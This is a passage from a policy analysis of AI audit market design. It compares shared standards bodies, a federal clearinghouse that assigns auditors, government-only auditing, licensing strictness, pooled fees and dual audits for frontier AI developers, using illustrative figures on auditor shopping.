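Every measure that specifies who chooses the auditor seems to leave the choice to the developer. None requires a developer to have two auditors at once. These laws would therefore make the market larger and more regular, but would still allow a sole auditor and auditor shopping.

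### One standard-setter and many auditors

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a single industry standards body for AI. There could still be several auditors, because writing the standard and checking who meets it are separate jobs.

For decades, one body has written the accounting rules for American companies, and hundreds of firms have audited against them. In product safety, MET and ETL even test many products to standards written by their competitor, UL. In Europe, about 50 notified bodies assess medical devices under one law.

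A shared standard can make entry easier. A new auditor doesn't have to persuade each client that its own definition of "safe" is right, and readers can more easily compare its reports with other firms'. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes the FRONTIER Act for this reason. The bill sets one public standard and licenses competing verifiers to test against it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical rules into law, because the verifiers' methods can then change as AI does.

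A standards body can become the sole auditor if it also does the inspections, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does for nuclear operators. It can also reduce the number of auditors without inspecting anyone. If developers controlled the body and it accepted only the tests that Accenture or METR already used, a rival auditor with a better method would need permission from the developers, its own clients, to use it.

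After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine or ban them. Most of its budget comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies. Several hundred small firms stopped auditing listed companies in the following years, but well over 200 still do.

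A similar board for AI could inspect two auditors or twenty, but much of its cost would be fixed because its inspectors would need to understand frontier models however many firms they inspected. With six clients paying the levy, the board might cost a noticeable fraction of what the audits cost. It would also compete with auditors for scarce specialists.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

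The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign a firm to each audit, so developers would not choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would also support new auditors financially, which makes this the proposal most clearly designed to produce several firms.

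Garcia and Siegel Singh might have preferred an independent federal agency to do the testing, but they argue in their memo that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made such agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. They therefore propose that private firms do the audits under government supervision. The clearinghouse would be federal, though, so political pressure could still affect which firms it accredits and where it sends them.

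If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, a newcomer would need to satisfy it once, instead of winning over six developers that already have favourites. But developers would have to open their most secret systems to a firm they did not choose. As long as the scheme is opt-in, developers that dislike this can stay out, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out.

### A government body as the only auditor

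In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes to work out which AI audits a government should do itself. They started with sectors that governments treat as critical infrastructure, preferred those with many new patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. The nine regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. They used European rules for the platforms and American rules for the rest.

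The study scored each regime on what it calls criticality, which is high when a failure would hurt outsiders, nobody understands the risks well, developers' claims are expensive to verify, and the information is sensitive. It also measured how concentrated each audited industry was, then examined how far public bodies designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

Public bodies were more involved where criticality and concentration were higher. In aviation, they played a large role in all three stages. In radio device security, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only checked the auditors.

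Frontier AI has few developers and scores high on every part of criticality, so the pattern suggests a large public role. But the nine cases were all high-risk, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether public auditors did better work. They assume a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions, and they say their study can't establish cause. Governments may audit aviation partly because they have long done so.

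Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that only put questions to the model. Even with this division of work, a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff.

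For a few tests, the same reasoning suggests that the government should be the only auditor. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know what would work, and governments keep that knowledge secret. Every extra firm that learned it could leak it. A second auditor might catch the first one's mistakes, but that benefit may not be worth the risk. A second government team could provide some of the same benefit more safely.

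Others would give the government a wider role. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than relying on a new private field that still has to grow. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government go first, because a private market will take time to develop, and then gradually hand work to firms it has approved.

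The handover to private firms could be difficult because they gain no experience while the government does the audits. Lack of experience also held back smaller British accounting firms. ARI's plan would work better if the government hired private firms as subcontractors from the start, or if government inspectors later left to found audit firms.

### Strict approval, loose approval and some ways around the choice

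Strict approval can keep out bad auditors, but it also raises costs for good ones. In the invented $600 million market that had room for three Cournot auditors, only two could survive if approval added more than about $7 million a year to each firm's fixed cost, and only one if it added more than $90 million. On these figures, a moderately strict licence would reduce the market from three auditors to two, but not to one.

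That assumes the licence selects better auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. An official who can't tell which tests are good may judge firms by their track record instead, which would protect whoever started first without improving quality.

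Loose approval rules let more firms in but make auditor shopping easier. If they admitted the four auditors in the earlier shopping example, each right 80% of the time, a developer with an unsafe model would have a 59% chance of getting a favourable report from at least one of them. If strict rules admitted only two auditors, each right 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 19%.

If a clearinghouse instead assigned one of the four loosely approved auditors at random, the chance would be 20%. Random assignment would limit auditor shopping almost as well as the strict licence did, while keeping four auditors instead of two. But it would not make careless auditors more careful, so a scheme for AI might also need central payment and repeat checks, as in Gujarat.

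Pooled fees could support more firms with the same total spending. Suppose half of the $600 million pays for the audits themselves. When each auditor had to cover its costs from its own clients' fees, six clients could support at most three firms. A pool could pay fixed costs directly, and the remaining $300 million would cover the fixed costs of five firms, even if most had only one client. But if two of the six developers opted out, and the pool's income and workload both fell by a third, only $200 million would remain for fixed costs, enough for three firms. The pool's budget would largely determine how many auditors existed, so whoever ran the pool would have great power.

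Compulsory auditor rotation would give new firms regular chances to win clients without increasing the amount of audit work, though in accounting it mostly moved clients among the largest firms. A regulator could wait to introduce it until three firms were licensed, so that a developer leaving one auditor could choose between the other two.

Of these measures, only requiring several auditors for each client directly rules out a sole auditor. If two auditors randomly assigned from the four loosely approved ones both had to approve a model, an unsafe model would pass 4% of the time. But a safe model would fail to get both approvals 36% of the time, so someone would have to settle disagreements. Two full audits would also cost about twice as much as one.

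ARI proposes that developers choose an accredited verifier and also receive audits that the government assigns. If the assigned auditor always had to be a different firm from the chosen verifier, six developers would create twelve auditing jobs, and there would have to be at least two firms. The assigned audits could be narrower than the chosen ones, which would keep the cost down and give a new auditor a smaller first job. They would also let the government check the developer's chosen verifier.
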